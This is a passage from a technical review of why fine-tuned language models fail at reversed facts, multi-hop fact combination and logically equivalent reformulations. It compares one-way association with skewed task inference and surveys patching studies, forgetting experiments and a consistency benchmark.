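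A pure reversal offers no such route. To name the director of "A Journey Through Time", a model would need to go from the film to Daphne Barrington, but it has not learned to go from the film to any intermediate item that leads to her. It can only propose names and check them, as the model trained by Chaudhry and colleagues did with the free-diver.

Written steps can sometimes let a model answer a reversed question, if the training data links the two facts indirectly. Allen-Zhu and Li found that GPT-4 could name the sentence that follows a given one in *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time, but the sentence before it only 0.8% of the time. With Bible verses, it could find the previous verse by writing out steps. It recalled the given verse's number, say 9:5, subtracted one, and recited verse 9:4. This works because Bible texts on the internet print verse numbers both before and after the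 verses, so the model has learned to go from text to number as well as from number to text. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest adding line numbers to important documents for this reason.

The direction of each link therefore matters more than the number of links. If a model has learned separately that Daphne Barrington directed a film and that the film won a prize at Venice, asking it to write out the steps should help it answer "Which festival honoured Daphne Barrington's film?", because both steps run in the trained direction. It should help little with "Who directed the film that won at Venice?", which requires recalling the same two facts in reverse.

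## Theories of why fine-tuning generalises unevenly and what a prompt can change

Some prompts recover an answer that a fine-tuned model seemed to have lost, and others make no difference. Two theories explain these outcomes differently. Under one-way association, training on a fact in one direction doesn't store the link in the other direction, so rewording the question can't help. Under skewed task inference, fine-tuning leaves an ability in place but makes the model less likely to apply it, so a suitable prompt can get the model to use it again.

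### One-way association in a table of scores

The simplest possible language model is a table with a row for each current token and a column for each next token. If Y[x, y] is the score for y after x, then:

P(y | x) = exp(Y[x, y]) / Σ exp(Y[x, y′])

The sum runs over all tokens y′. Take four tokens: A for Daphne Barrington, B for her film, C for the festival that honoured it, and D for something unrelated. If every score starts at zero, every next token has a probability of 25%. A training step on "A → B" changes only row A:

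new row A = old row A + η × (target − current probabilities)

The target is 1 for B and 0 for the other tokens, and η is the step size. With η = 1, the first step changes row A from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (−0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25), which raises P(B | A) from 25% to 48%. A second step raises it to 65%. Row B is still all zeros, so P(A | B) stays at 25% however long this training continues.

Now suppose that training also includes "B → C" and continues until the table looks like this:

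| Current token | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.25 | 3.75 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| B | −1.25 | −1.25 | 3.75 | −1.25 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model gives B after A, and C after B, each with a probability of 98%. But P(C | A) is only 0.7%, well below chance, because raising the probability of B in row A lowered every other probability in that row. If the model writes out B first, it can use row B and reaches C with a probability of 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%.

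In this model, a prompt can help only by leading the language model to a row that contains the answer. Writing out the steps does this for A → C. For the reversal B → A, no row gives A a high score, so the language model can only check candidate names one at a time.

### What the theorems say

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved versions of this result for two simplified models. In one, each token is a random vector, and the score for token y following token x is xᵀΘy, where Θ is a trainable matrix. The training data contains many pairs in both directions and one pair in a single direction. If the vectors have enough dimensions, then with high probability the model can fit its training data as closely as desired while the probability of the missing reversal stays below 2/m, where m is the number of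 tokens. With 800 tokens, that is 0.25%. The result also covers models that start from pretrained weights, if their initial predictions on the new pairs are close to chance.

The other model is a transformer, the standard design for language models, with a single layer. Under the paper's assumptions it reduces to the table above. Every sentence has three tokens (an entity, a relation and another entity), all scores start at zero, and training uses one sentence at a time. The vocabulary size M must be far above 100, and the step size η must be below 1 but not extremely small. After enough steps t on N training sentences, for some constant c > 0:

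P(answer in the trained direction) ≥ 1 − (M − 1) × (Mηt/N)^(−c)

P(answer in the untrained direction) ≤ 1/M

The first bound approaches 1 as training continues, while the second never rises above chance. Under the same conditions, a model that has separately learned A → B and B → C assigns C a probability of at most 1/M directly after A.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the standard training objective, which rewards predicting the next token. They point out that if the objective treated both directions alike, a model trained on "John is tall" might wrongly learn to write "tall is John".

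They also trained a 24-layer transformer from scratch on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. It learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 60 missing reversals. Models with 12 and 48 layers also failed, as did models with other vocabulary sizes. The theory therefore applies beyond single-layer models, though these tests used tiny datasets of artificial symbols.

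A model trained on 700 sequences that stated a fact and then its reverse could complete the reverse for pairings it had not seen, if the original fact came earlier in the same sequence. This fits the finding that models can reverse a fact when it is supplied in the prompt.

### Where the table stops resembling a large model

The table in the proof predicts the next token from the entity in the prompt alone and ignores the relation, so questions about Daphne Barrington's film and her birthplace would get the same answer. Training on reversals of other pairs can't help either, because each entity has its own row. Large models use the same weights for many entities and relations, so they can generalise in ways the table can't.

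Zhu and colleagues found one such exception themselves. When the three entities in a chain shared a token, as "order 57", "invoice 57" and "receipt 57" do, the model could go directly from the first to the last, even if it had not seen that chain's links combined. Real names and facts often overlap like this, so experiments with unrelated symbols may understate what ordinary fine-tuning teaches.

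A transformer's attention layer has separate "value" and "output" matrices, which theorists often merge into one to simplify proofs. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that merging them can change whether a model generalises. They trained one-layer models on facts such as where people live and, for some of those people, what language they speak. The model with separate matrices could infer the language of the others, but the merged version could not. With separate matrices, training favours solutions that reuse a few patterns, such as "Paris goes with French", over solutions that store every person separately.

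Huang and colleagues found the same ability in five language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They taught the models where invented people lived, but gave the languages of only a fifth of them. For the rest, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 always ranked the right language first among ten answers, and the other two models nearly always did. The models also learned false rules, such as one pairing Paris with Japanese, though less reliably, and Qwen 2's average rank on that test was no better than chance. So fine-tuned models can learn some consequences that never appear in their training data, but can learn spurious ones in the same way.

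Ma and colleagues proved that a one-layer model with separate matrices still fails at reversals if it trains only on facts in one direction. When the question is reversed, the right name scores the same as the other names. This matches the finding that fine-tuned GPT-3 models gave the right name no higher probability than a random one. If the training data also contains statements of the form "A is A", the right name scores highest. The proof assumes that the model represents a relation and its reverse, such as "husband" and "wife", as exact opposites.

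In a real model with one billion weights, the wording of these extra statements mattered. "The name of Alice is Alice" did not help, but "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" led to the 50% accuracy on reversals mentioned earlier. Accuracy was close to 100% when the names were one-token numbers, and about 10% when they were three tokens long. Transformers are therefore not limited to one-way association, but overcoming it took different training data, so this is not evidence that a prompt could do so after ordinary fine-tuning.

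### Skewed task inference

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, start from the idea that a model implicitly infers which task a prompt poses. If t stands for a possible task, the probability of answer y to prompt x is:

P(y | x) = Σ_t P(t | x) × P(y | t, x)

P(t | x) is the weight the model gives to task t for prompt x, and P(y | t, x) reflects how it performs that task. Kotha and colleagues propose that fine-tuning shifts the weights towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data, even when the prompt calls for a different task.

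Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.9 to treating a quiz question as a quiz question, and is right 80% of the time when it treats it that way. If it is never right otherwise, its accuracy is 72%. Fine-tuning on true-or-false questions might reduce the weight to 0.1, which would cut accuracy to 8% even though the model's knowledge is intact. A prompt that raised the weight to 0.7 would bring accuracy back to 56%. But if fine-tuning had reduced the model's ability to answer quiz questions from 80% to 10%, a prompt that changed only this weight could not raise accuracy above 10%.

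They tested this with a transformer trained on linear regression problems. Each prompt gave several inputs with noisy outputs from a hidden rule y = w·x, then asked for the output for a new input. In some prompts w came from a fixed list, and in others it could take any value. The best prediction blends two methods:

ŷ = g × ŷ_list + (1 − g) × ŷ_general

Here g is the probability, given the examples, that w came from the list. Kotha and colleagues then fine-tuned the model only on problems from the list. It got better at those problems and worse at the others, as expected if g had become too high.

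To check whether the general method had survived, Kotha and colleagues changed the prompts to look less like the fine-tuning data. Suppose the list contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and the true slope is 1.2. For an input of 5, the right answer is 6, but a model that relies too heavily on the list will answer close to 5. If all the example outputs are multiplied by 3, the slope becomes 3.6. That is far from both slopes on the list, so the model should use the general method and answer 18, which is then divided by 3 to get 6. This technique, called conjugate prompting, recovered some of the lost accuracy without changing the weights.

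Most fine-tuning data for language models is in English, so translating a prompt into another language can make it look less like that data while still requiring the same skill. One test used prompts in which the worked examples demonstrated one task, but the final line could be read as an instruction to do another. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions were less likely than the original models to follow the examples, and translating the prompts reduced this loss. Translation also restored some of a model's ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which it had lost through fine-tuning on computer code. This second result is more relevant here because it concerns a logical relation.

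A smaller loss in French doesn't necessarily make French the better choice for a user, since many models start out weaker in French. The translation results could also mean that fine-tuning damaged the skill mainly in English. The regression experiment is easier to interpret because rescaling doesn't change the general method's task.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the same idea by intervening inside models. A function vector is a set of numbers that represents the task a model is performing, extracted while the model reads worked examples. After fine-tuning models on a series of other tasks, they added the original model's vector for an old task to the fine-tuned model's internal state. In one setting, this raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending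 to a passage, by an average of 7.3 points. In another, subtracting the vector for the newest task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. The results for the added vectors are somewhat flattering because they use the best of five layers, but the findings are still good evidence that part of the old ability had survived.

Even if a fine-tuned model retains an ability, an ordinary prompt may not recover it. Fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on a series of classification tasks lowered its HellaSwag score from 57.9 to 47.4 without worked examples in the prompt, and from 59.0 to 24.2 with five. Worked examples are a standard way to show a model which task to perform, but here the fine-tuned model scored much worse with them.

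### When the format takes over

The clearest cases of a model performing the wrong task involve the format of its answers. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5, a model with 13 billion weights, to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. They then gave it trivia questions, each with a worked example in the prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers were "True" or "False", and its accuracy had fallen from 17.6% to 0.15%. It also answered "True" when asked to summarise a report about a Grand Prix.

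Wang and colleagues call this format specialisation and found that it happens very early in training. They compared the weight changes produced by the real data with those produced by the same data with shuffled labels, from which a model can learn only the format. The two sets of changes pointed in almost the same direction at the start of training but had little in common after 400 steps.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, ProMoT, begins with prompt tuning, which trains a string of numbers that captures most of the format. They then fine-tune the weights with the string attached, and remove it when the model has to do a different task. Accuracy on trivia questions was 17.6%, the same as before fine-tuning. When every training input instead included a worked example in ordinary language, accuracy fell to 0.03%.

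ProMoT shows that a model can learn to judge whether one sentence follows from another without losing its ability to answer trivia questions. But it prevents that loss during training, so it doesn't show that a later prompt could reverse the loss, and the worked example in the trivia prompts failed to do so.

After fine-tuning, newer models can break formatting rules in subtler ways. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on mathematics raised a model's accuracy from 40.6% to 65%, while its score for following difficult instructions fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. In one case, the model solved a problem correctly but used a capital R when the prompt required lowercase.

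### A small study that seems to disagree

Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs via Prompting, Fine-Tuning*, found that fine-tuning made three small GPT-2 models less sensitive to the wording of a prompt. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Without fine-tuning, the models' accuracy fell sharply when the prompt asked for "good" or "bad" instead of "positive" or "negative". After the models were fine-tuned on one wording, their accuracy stayed high on all three wordings tested.

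This is compatible with skewed task inference. A model that gives nearly all its weight to classifying film reviews should classify them however the prompt is worded. This skew would cause problems only when the prompt set a different task, which Raja and Vats didn't test.

The comparison also has two weaknesses. With five worked examples in the prompt, the original models scored only 48.5–53.5% on a task with two possible answers, so they had little accuracy to lose. The fine-tuned models appear to have chosen between two classes directly, while the original models had to write a label, which would make changing the label words a much harder test for the original models. The study did not include negations or implications either, so it provides little evidence about logical consistency.

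### How long a suppressed ability survives

If fine-tuning only suppresses an ability, it matters how long the ability lasts. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of its rules. The models soon stopped producing text that used the other half, but they could still interpret those rules when they appeared in a prompt. They lost that ability too, but only after many times more training.

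The same thing happened when Luo and colleagues trained a model on English and French, then fine-tuned it only on English. The model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representation of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100. It recovered its French immediately if the researchers added French text back to the training data before that deterioration began, but relearned it much less easily if they did so afterwards. Tests on two larger coding models showed a similar gap only in some cases.

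In the grammar experiments, the time until the ability was suppressed was proportional to 1/η, and the time until it deteriorated was proportional to 1/η², where η is the step size. Halving the step size would double the first period and quadruple the second. A prompt has the best chance of recovering an ability between those two points, and smaller steps make that interval longer.

Which weights change also matters, at least in theory. Lee, Sohn and Lee (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning*, analysed a simplified transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. Let σ² be the unavoidable error from noise, E the additional error from always predicting zero, and d the number of input variables. With an unlimited number of examples in the prompt, the error is:

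Before fine-tuning: σ²

After fine-tuning all the attention weights on one task without examples: σ² + E

After fine-tuning only the value matrix: σ² + E/(d + 4)²

In the second case, the model does no better than one that ignores its prompt, even on the task it was fine-tuned for, so adding more examples would not help. With d = 10, training only the value matrix leaves about 0.5% of E, but it gives a larger error when the prompt contains no examples. That error is σ² + 2E/(d + 4), or about 14% of E above the minimum, whereas training all the attention weights reaches the minimum. This is a model of regression, not language, but it is a counterexample to the idea that fine-tuning always leaves in-context learning intact.

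### Which failures fit which theory

| Failure | Theory that fits better | Prompt most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the director when given only the film | One-way association | One that supplies the fact or leads the model to try candidate names |
| Combining two facts learned separately in fine-tuning | One-way association | A request for written steps |
| Answering "True" to a trivia question | Skewed task inference | One that looks unlike the fine-tuning data |
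| Failing to recall a fact from initial training that the model can complete in its original context | Closer to skewed task inference | A request to recall related facts |
| Changing an answer after a double negation | Unclear | Unclear |

The fourth row is only a loose fit, because a model can recognise the task and still fail to find the fact. A model might fail on double negations because it misreads the task or because it lacks a reliable way to process the negations, and neither theory makes a firm prediction. Under a separate theory, models fail on reversals because of how they represent the same concept in different roles.

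Both mechanisms can operate in one model. One-way association explains why Llama 3 8B needed written steps to combine the facts about Russ and Hay, and skewed task inference may explain why it used steps poorly after Balesni and colleagues trained it only on short answers. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) cites a study with a similar pattern, in which fine-tuning on answers without reasoning could suppress written reasoning, but the models often remained accurate when given valid reasoning.

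One way to distinguish a surviving ability from a one-way association is to try prompts that contain neither the answer nor any fact that leads to it. If such a prompt reliably produces the right answer on new items, the ability must have survived in the weights. Failure is weaker evidence, because a better prompt might still exist. The case for one-way association is stronger when the right answer is also no more probable than a random alternative, and when the experimenters know that the training data contained no other route to the answer.

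## Measurements inside fine-tuned models

When a fine-tuned model gives a wrong answer, the fact it needed may be missing from its weights, or present in a form that the rest of the computation can't use. Both faults can produce the same wrong answer, but the numbers that the model computes along the way differ. Several groups have examined those numbers, and some have changed them to see whether the answer changes.

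### Layers, hidden states and patching

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer the token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents what the model has computed at that point in the text so far. Each layer adds to the state from the layer below:

h_l = h_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

Here a_l is the information attention adds from the text up to that point, and m_l is the output of a network that processes each token separately. Many researchers think these networks store much of a model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

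Computation runs only from lower layers to higher ones. If the model identifies a bridge entity at layer 20, the first 19 layers can't use that result, even though they may store the fact needed for the next step.

Patching replaces a hidden state with one from another layer or another prompt, then lets the computation continue. If the answer changes, the state at that location affected the answer. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) used patching on questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", which models had to answer from facts learned in initial training. It first identified what a hidden state represented by copying the state into a prompt that led the model to describe it. In LLaMA 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the bridge entity (here John Lennon) first became detectable at about layer 9 on average, and the answer (Yoko Ono) at about layer 16.

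Biran and colleagues then took questions that a model got wrong despite encoding both facts, and copied a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one. With the best choice of layers, this corrected 32–66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token. They infer that the second step sometimes starts too late, in layers that lack the fact it needs. They also expected that asking the model to write out its steps would work far better than copying states.

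The bridge entity does not always appear before the final answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly and for which they could detect both the first bridge entity and the final answer. The answer appeared at an earlier layer than the bridge in 37% of these two-hop questions and 70% of these four-hop questions. They propose that the model recalls many related items at once and then selects among them, instead of always working through the chain in order.

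### Facts that a model can recite but not combine

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) applied patching to facts added by fine-tuning. They took the facts from a biomedical and an academic database, after checking that the original models could answer at most about 6% of questions about them. One training question was "Which gene or protein is expressed in embryo?" (answer IGFBP3). Another asked which drug targets IGFBP3 (answer mecasermin). The chaining question, which was not in training, asked which drug targets the genes or proteins expressed in an embryo.

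In an intersection task, a model had to name what two items have in common. For example, after learning that the protein ALB carries the drug acitretin and that ALB carries propiolactone, it had to name the protein that carries both. Recalling either fact is enough to produce the right answer, so this task requires much less combining of facts.

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 1,000 biomedical facts at once. Qwen2.5-7B could then recall 99.6% of the facts but answered only 12.4% of the chaining questions. They tried two remedies that left the weights alone. One was a prompt that asked for two reasoning steps, and the other was a patch that copied the hidden state of the starting item ("embryo") from one layer to another within the same question. These are the scores, in per cent:

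| Model | Chaining, direct | Chaining, with steps | Chaining, best patch | Intersection, direct | Intersection, with steps | Intersection, best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.8 | 13.2 | 44.0 | 79.3 | 24.3 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.4 | 28.8 | 54.2 | 79.8 | 38.7 | 98.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.4 | 39.0 | 50.4 | 77.4 | 39.8 | 95.6 |

For the largest model, asking for steps tripled accuracy on the chaining questions but roughly halved it on the intersection questions. The gain on chaining grew with model size, from 5 to 27 points.

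### Why the patch and the prompt are hard to compare

Dai and colleagues conclude that patching recovers far more than prompting does. But the patch scores are an upper bound, because choosing the patch requires knowing the answer. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so there are 784 pairs of layers to copy between. Copying a layer to itself leaves the model unchanged, which leaves 756 real patches. Patching was scored as correct on a question if any pair produced the right answer, whereas prompting had one attempt. If each real patch had an independent 0.1% chance of being right by luck, at least one would succeed 53% of the time. Similar patches have similar effects, so luck must account for much less than that, but the extra attempts still favour patching.

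As a control, Dai and colleagues inserted the state of an unrelated item, which raised the 7B model's chaining score only to 19.4%. But this control copied the state into the same layer it came from, so it had at most 28 attempts per question. The locations of the successful patches are better evidence against luck. Most of these patches moved a state from an early or late layer into a middle one. In the 3B model, states from the original training question worked at much the same pairs of layers as states from the chaining question (correlation 0.80).

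The score for written steps is probably too low. If the model could recall each fact 99.6% of the time and use the first to look up the second, it should get about 99% of the chaining questions right, but it got 39%. The test may account for some of the shortfall. Answers were marked wrong if they lacked the label "Answer:", and the general limit of 64 tokens, if it also applied here, could have cut some of them off. Fine-tuning only on short answers may also have made the models worse at writing steps, as it may have done to Llama 3 8B in the experiment with Russ and Hay. Many genes are active in an embryo, so a model could also begin with a true fact that leads to a different drug. Dai and colleagues do not measure these effects separately.

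The same problems could explain much of the drop on the intersection task. The drop is still a useful warning that a prompt can help with one consequence of the fine-tuning data and hurt with another, even in the same model.

### A diagnosis based on where facts are stored

Dai and colleagues believe that fine-tuning leaves new facts in early or late layers, while the middle layers combine them. They fine-tuned models on only the facts behind a single chaining question and tested patches throughout training. Among the runs in which Qwen2.5-7B eventually learned to answer the question, it could answer without a patch in only 5% when it could first recite the facts. At that point, some patch already fully restored the answer in 63% of these runs.

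They suggest that training then has little reason to finish the job. Once a model recites a fact correctly, its prediction error is close to zero, so later steps barely change the weights. Their remedy adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

penalty = ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Both states belong to the starting item, one halfway up the layer stack and the other three-quarters of the way up. Training uses a penalty to move the middle state towards the late one. The training used no chaining questions, and the trained model needed no patches. Accuracy on chaining rose from 9.6% to 18.7% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 13.2% to 15.7% in Llama 3.2 3B, so both models still failed more than 80% of the chaining questions. Applying the same penalty to the words just before the starting item had no effect, which suggests that the gain did not come from adding a penalty alone.

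### The new word and the old entity

Shi offers a different diagnosis. His experiments used false edits from *MQuAKE*, such as "Gelato was created in Portugal". The fine-tuned model could answer "Portugal" when asked directly where gelato was created. But when asked for the capital of the country where gelato originated, it answered "Rome".

To find out what the second step was using, Shi looked at the hidden state at the end of the phrase that describes the country. He compared it with the original model's state for the new country's name in a neutral sentence, such as "This is about Portugal". The measure was a relative squared distance, which is zero if the two states are identical. These are the medians at layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B:

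| Model | Distance from the new entity |
|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.70 |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | 0.79 |
| After fine-tuning with Shi's added loss | 0.16 |

Ordinary fine-tuning moved the state slightly further from the new entity. In 62% of the questions, the state was still no closer to the new entity than to the old one. Shi interprets this to mean that fine-tuning trains the model to produce "Portugal" near the output, while the second step still retrieves Italy in the middle layers.

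Patching supports this. Shi replaced the state at the end of the description with the original model's state for the new entity, at one of the middle layers. On fill-in versions of 213 two-hop questions, this raised the accuracy of models fine-tuned by existing methods from 21–28% to 54–55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. In models trained with the added loss, inserting the state for the old entity cut accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

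In this patch, Shi supplied the correct bridge entity from outside the model. The patch in the embryo example moved a state that the model had computed itself, so the two are not comparable. Shi's results are strong evidence that the second step still works when it receives the right entity, but they don't show that the fine-tuned model had a usable version of that entity anywhere.

The added loss trains the model to produce that version itself:

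total loss = ordinary loss + 3 × (read + keep)

The "read" term is the distance described above, measured on phrases such as "the country of origin of gelato". The "keep" term penalises changes to the same kind of phrase about other subjects, so that pizza's country of origin doesn't also change to Portugal. Shi chose layer 24 because the original model kept 99% of its correct answers when access to the bridge was cut off from that layer upwards, so the second step had finished using the bridge by then.

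On the 213 questions, accuracy rose from 30% with ordinary fine-tuning to 71% with the added loss. The original model scored 54% on the same chains with its own facts. Under a stricter score, which rejected any answer that also named the bridge or the old answer, accuracy was 15% with ordinary fine-tuning and 50% with the added loss. Adding reasoning practice to the fine-tuning data, as the earlier method CaKE does, gave 27% on the ordinary score.

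### Stored in the wrong place or written in the wrong form

Shi also tested the penalty that Dai and colleagues designed. Models trained with it scored 23% on the 213 questions, no better than with ordinary fine-tuning, and only 11% on Llama 3 8B. After training with the penalty, Llama 3 8B recalled 7% of the unrelated facts it had recalled beforehand, compared with 65% after ordinary fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues had checked that their models still recalled the newly taught facts, but that check would not detect the loss of older ones.

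The two papers tested the penalty under very different conditions:

| | Biomedical chaining test | Edited-fact test |
|---|---|---|
| Facts per training run | 1,000 | Usually one |
| First fact in the chain | New | Replaces one the model knew |
| Second fact in the chain | New | Known from initial training |
| Size of the models | 1–3 billion weights | 7–8 billion weights |
| What counted as correct | The whole answer matches | The right answer appears in the output, under either of two wordings |

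In an edited model, the old entity competes with the new one. If the late layers still represent Italy, or merely prepare to output the word "Portugal", copying their state into the middle layers wouldn't give the second step a representation of Portugal to work with. Training with the penalty on only one edit also provides little variety, which may be why the penalty did so much damage. Neither problem has to arise when a model learns a thousand facts about items for which it has no competing answers, so the failure in Shi's test doesn't refute the modest gains in the biomedical test.

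However, Shi's remedy does not depend on an old entity being present. He also tested it on Balesni and colleagues' invented people, who have real favourites and workplaces, teaching 20 facts at a time. Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%.

A new second fact may cause a separate problem. Zhang and colleagues found that the lower layers of their small models represented the bridge entity correctly, but the models failed if they had learned the second fact only in isolation. When a model answers a single-hop question, its lower layers can find the answer, and its upper layers only have to pass it to the output. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact themselves, which training on that fact in isolation never required. When Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers to look up the same facts from hidden states instead of words, accuracy on these questions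 improved substantially.

Both faults could affect the biomedical questions, because both facts are new to the model. Most of Shi's evidence concerns questions whose second fact the model already knew and could use. When he edited both facts, the answer was a word from the fine-tuning data, and ordinary fine-tuning already does well on such questions.

Shi's diagnosis is better supported for edited facts. His patches worked in both directions, while control patches with the wrong entities did not. Storage location alone also does not seem to explain other failures. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues forced a model to store first facts in its lower layers and second facts above them, but it still could not combine them. For two facts that are both new, the question remains open. A direct test would measure Shi's distances on the biomedical data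 and add his loss to the same training runs.

### Reversal as a failure to bind concepts

If a model represents an entity differently when reading it than when producing it, that difference may also explain reversal failures. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, suggest that a model fails to connect the Daphne Barrington it reads at the start of a sentence with the Daphne Barrington it must produce at the end of one. Psychologists and neuroscientists use "binding" to mean joining separate pieces of information into one concept.

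Wang and Sun trained small transformers from scratch on artificial facts. For one group of entities, the training data included every fact in both directions, so the models could learn that one direction implies the other. For another group, it included only one direction, and Wang and Sun tested the models on the other. When each entity had its own single symbol, the models did well, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. When each entity instead had a two-token name, like a first name and surname, accuracy on the reversals fell to 0%.

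They blame two things. One is the inconsistency between the entity as read and the entity as produced. The other is interference between entities with overlapping names. Suppose a and b are the internal representations of two people called Daphne, and α and β are the activity patterns that produce them. If g_a and g_b are the gradients of the training error for each person, then one training step of size η changes the first representation by:

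Δa = −η (‖α‖² g_a + (α·β) g_b)

The second term comes from the other Daphne. If the overlap α·β is a fifth of ‖α‖², a correction meant for b also moves a by a fifth as much as the same correction meant for a would.

Wang and Sun then built models that predict the internal representation of the next entity instead of its name. These models could reverse facts to a considerable extent, though accuracy fell in deeper models and when more entities shared parts of their names. Adding a component that kept the entities apart recovered much of the lost accuracy. This supports both explanations, but Wang and Sun had to tell the models where each entity's representation was, and they did not measure inconsistency inside a large fine-tuned model.

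Coda-Forno and colleagues found evidence in hidden states that models store the two directions of a fact separately. In models that had learned to reverse facts through masked training, the hidden states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart. In Gemma 3 4B, a simple classifier could not distinguish the difference between a fact and its reverse from the difference between two unrelated facts. A correct reversed answer is therefore not good evidence that a model stores both directions as one piece of knowledge.

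Some models do develop a shared structure. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models from scratch on 1,000 artificial families, leaving out who was whose mother or father in half of them. With strong weight decay, a setting that discourages large weights, some models inferred the missing relations almost perfectly, while others trained in the same way failed. In a successful model, a simple score could represent each relation r between a subject s and an object o:

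score = sᵀ M_r o

Reversing the relation then only requires transposing the matrix M_r, which swaps the roles of s and o. When Kim and colleagues edited a fact in a model with this structure, related facts changed to match, whereas in models without it, the edit succeeded but the related facts did not update. All the successes in this group of studies came from changing the model's training or design.

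### What a written name changes

These measurements add to the explanation of why written steps help. If the model first writes "Gelato was created in Portugal", it processes "Portugal" from the first layer. The hidden state at that word should resemble the one Shi had to insert by patching, and it is available early enough for the second step.

This is an inference, because neither study tests it directly. Shi did not ask for written steps, and Dai and colleagues did not examine hidden states while their models wrote such steps. The closest evidence comes from prompts in which Shi wrote the name himself. On a separate set of chains, the original Qwen2.5-7B answered 6% of questions when the prompt described the bridge entity and 34% when the prompt named it. Inserting the entity's hidden state at the best single layer gave 20%. On the invented people, Llama 3 8B scored 67% when the question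 named the real entity, compared with 17% after ordinary fine-tuning when the question did not name it.

Liu and colleagues offer another untested explanation. They think a written bridge entity adds context that makes the right answer easier to recall, and that the model doesn't necessarily look up the second fact from that entity alone. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could let the model write "Portugal", then block later tokens from drawing on anything before that word except the relation in the question. If the model still answers "Lisbon", the written name is enough for it to look up the second fact.

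The same reasoning applies to reversals only once the missing name is in the text, whether a list supplies it or the model generates it. This is consistent with the saliency evidence that listed names strongly influence the answer.

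## Benchmark trials of better prompts against further training

Prompting has had mixed results on logically equivalent questions, such as those about rain and wet ground, even though answering them doesn't depend on facts that the model may have failed to learn in fine-tuning. Asking for written steps made a large difference to an older open model but almost none to two recent commercial ones.

### One question in five versions

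Gu and Chen built their benchmark, CRTBench, from 350 families of questions, 50 in each of seven areas of logic. Each family has a base question and four reformulations, which makes 1,750 questions. The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

Every family includes a double negation and a "negation flip", such as "Is the ground not wet?", which usually reverses the correct answer. The other two reformulations vary by family. Contrapositives appear in 290 families, rewritten quantifiers (words such as "all" and "some") in 60, and De Morgan rewrites in 50. Another 300 reformulations use the passive voice, which changes the wording but not the logic, so they serve as a control.

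These results are percentages. Each of the last three columns gives the share of families in which the model correctly answered both the base question and that column's reformulation.

| Model | Base question | All five versions | Contrapositive | Double negation | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 98.0 |
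| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 94.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini answered almost all the base questions correctly but failed 139 of the 350 families. More than half of these failures were on contrapositives, which may be harder questions and not just different wordings. In the base version, the rule applies directly to "it is raining". In the contrapositive version, the rule says that if the ground is not wet, it is not raining, so the model has to work out that rain rules out dry ground.

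Gu and Chen queried these models in April 2026. Companies have since released stronger ones, so the scores probably no longer reflect the best models.

### Requested steps and trained reasoning

Gu and Chen then prompted the models to think step by step about the logical structure of the problem. GPT-5.4-mini's family consistency rose from 60.3% to 61.7%, a net gain of five families, which is well within the margin of error of about five percentage points. GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%, whether its built-in reasoning was off or on.

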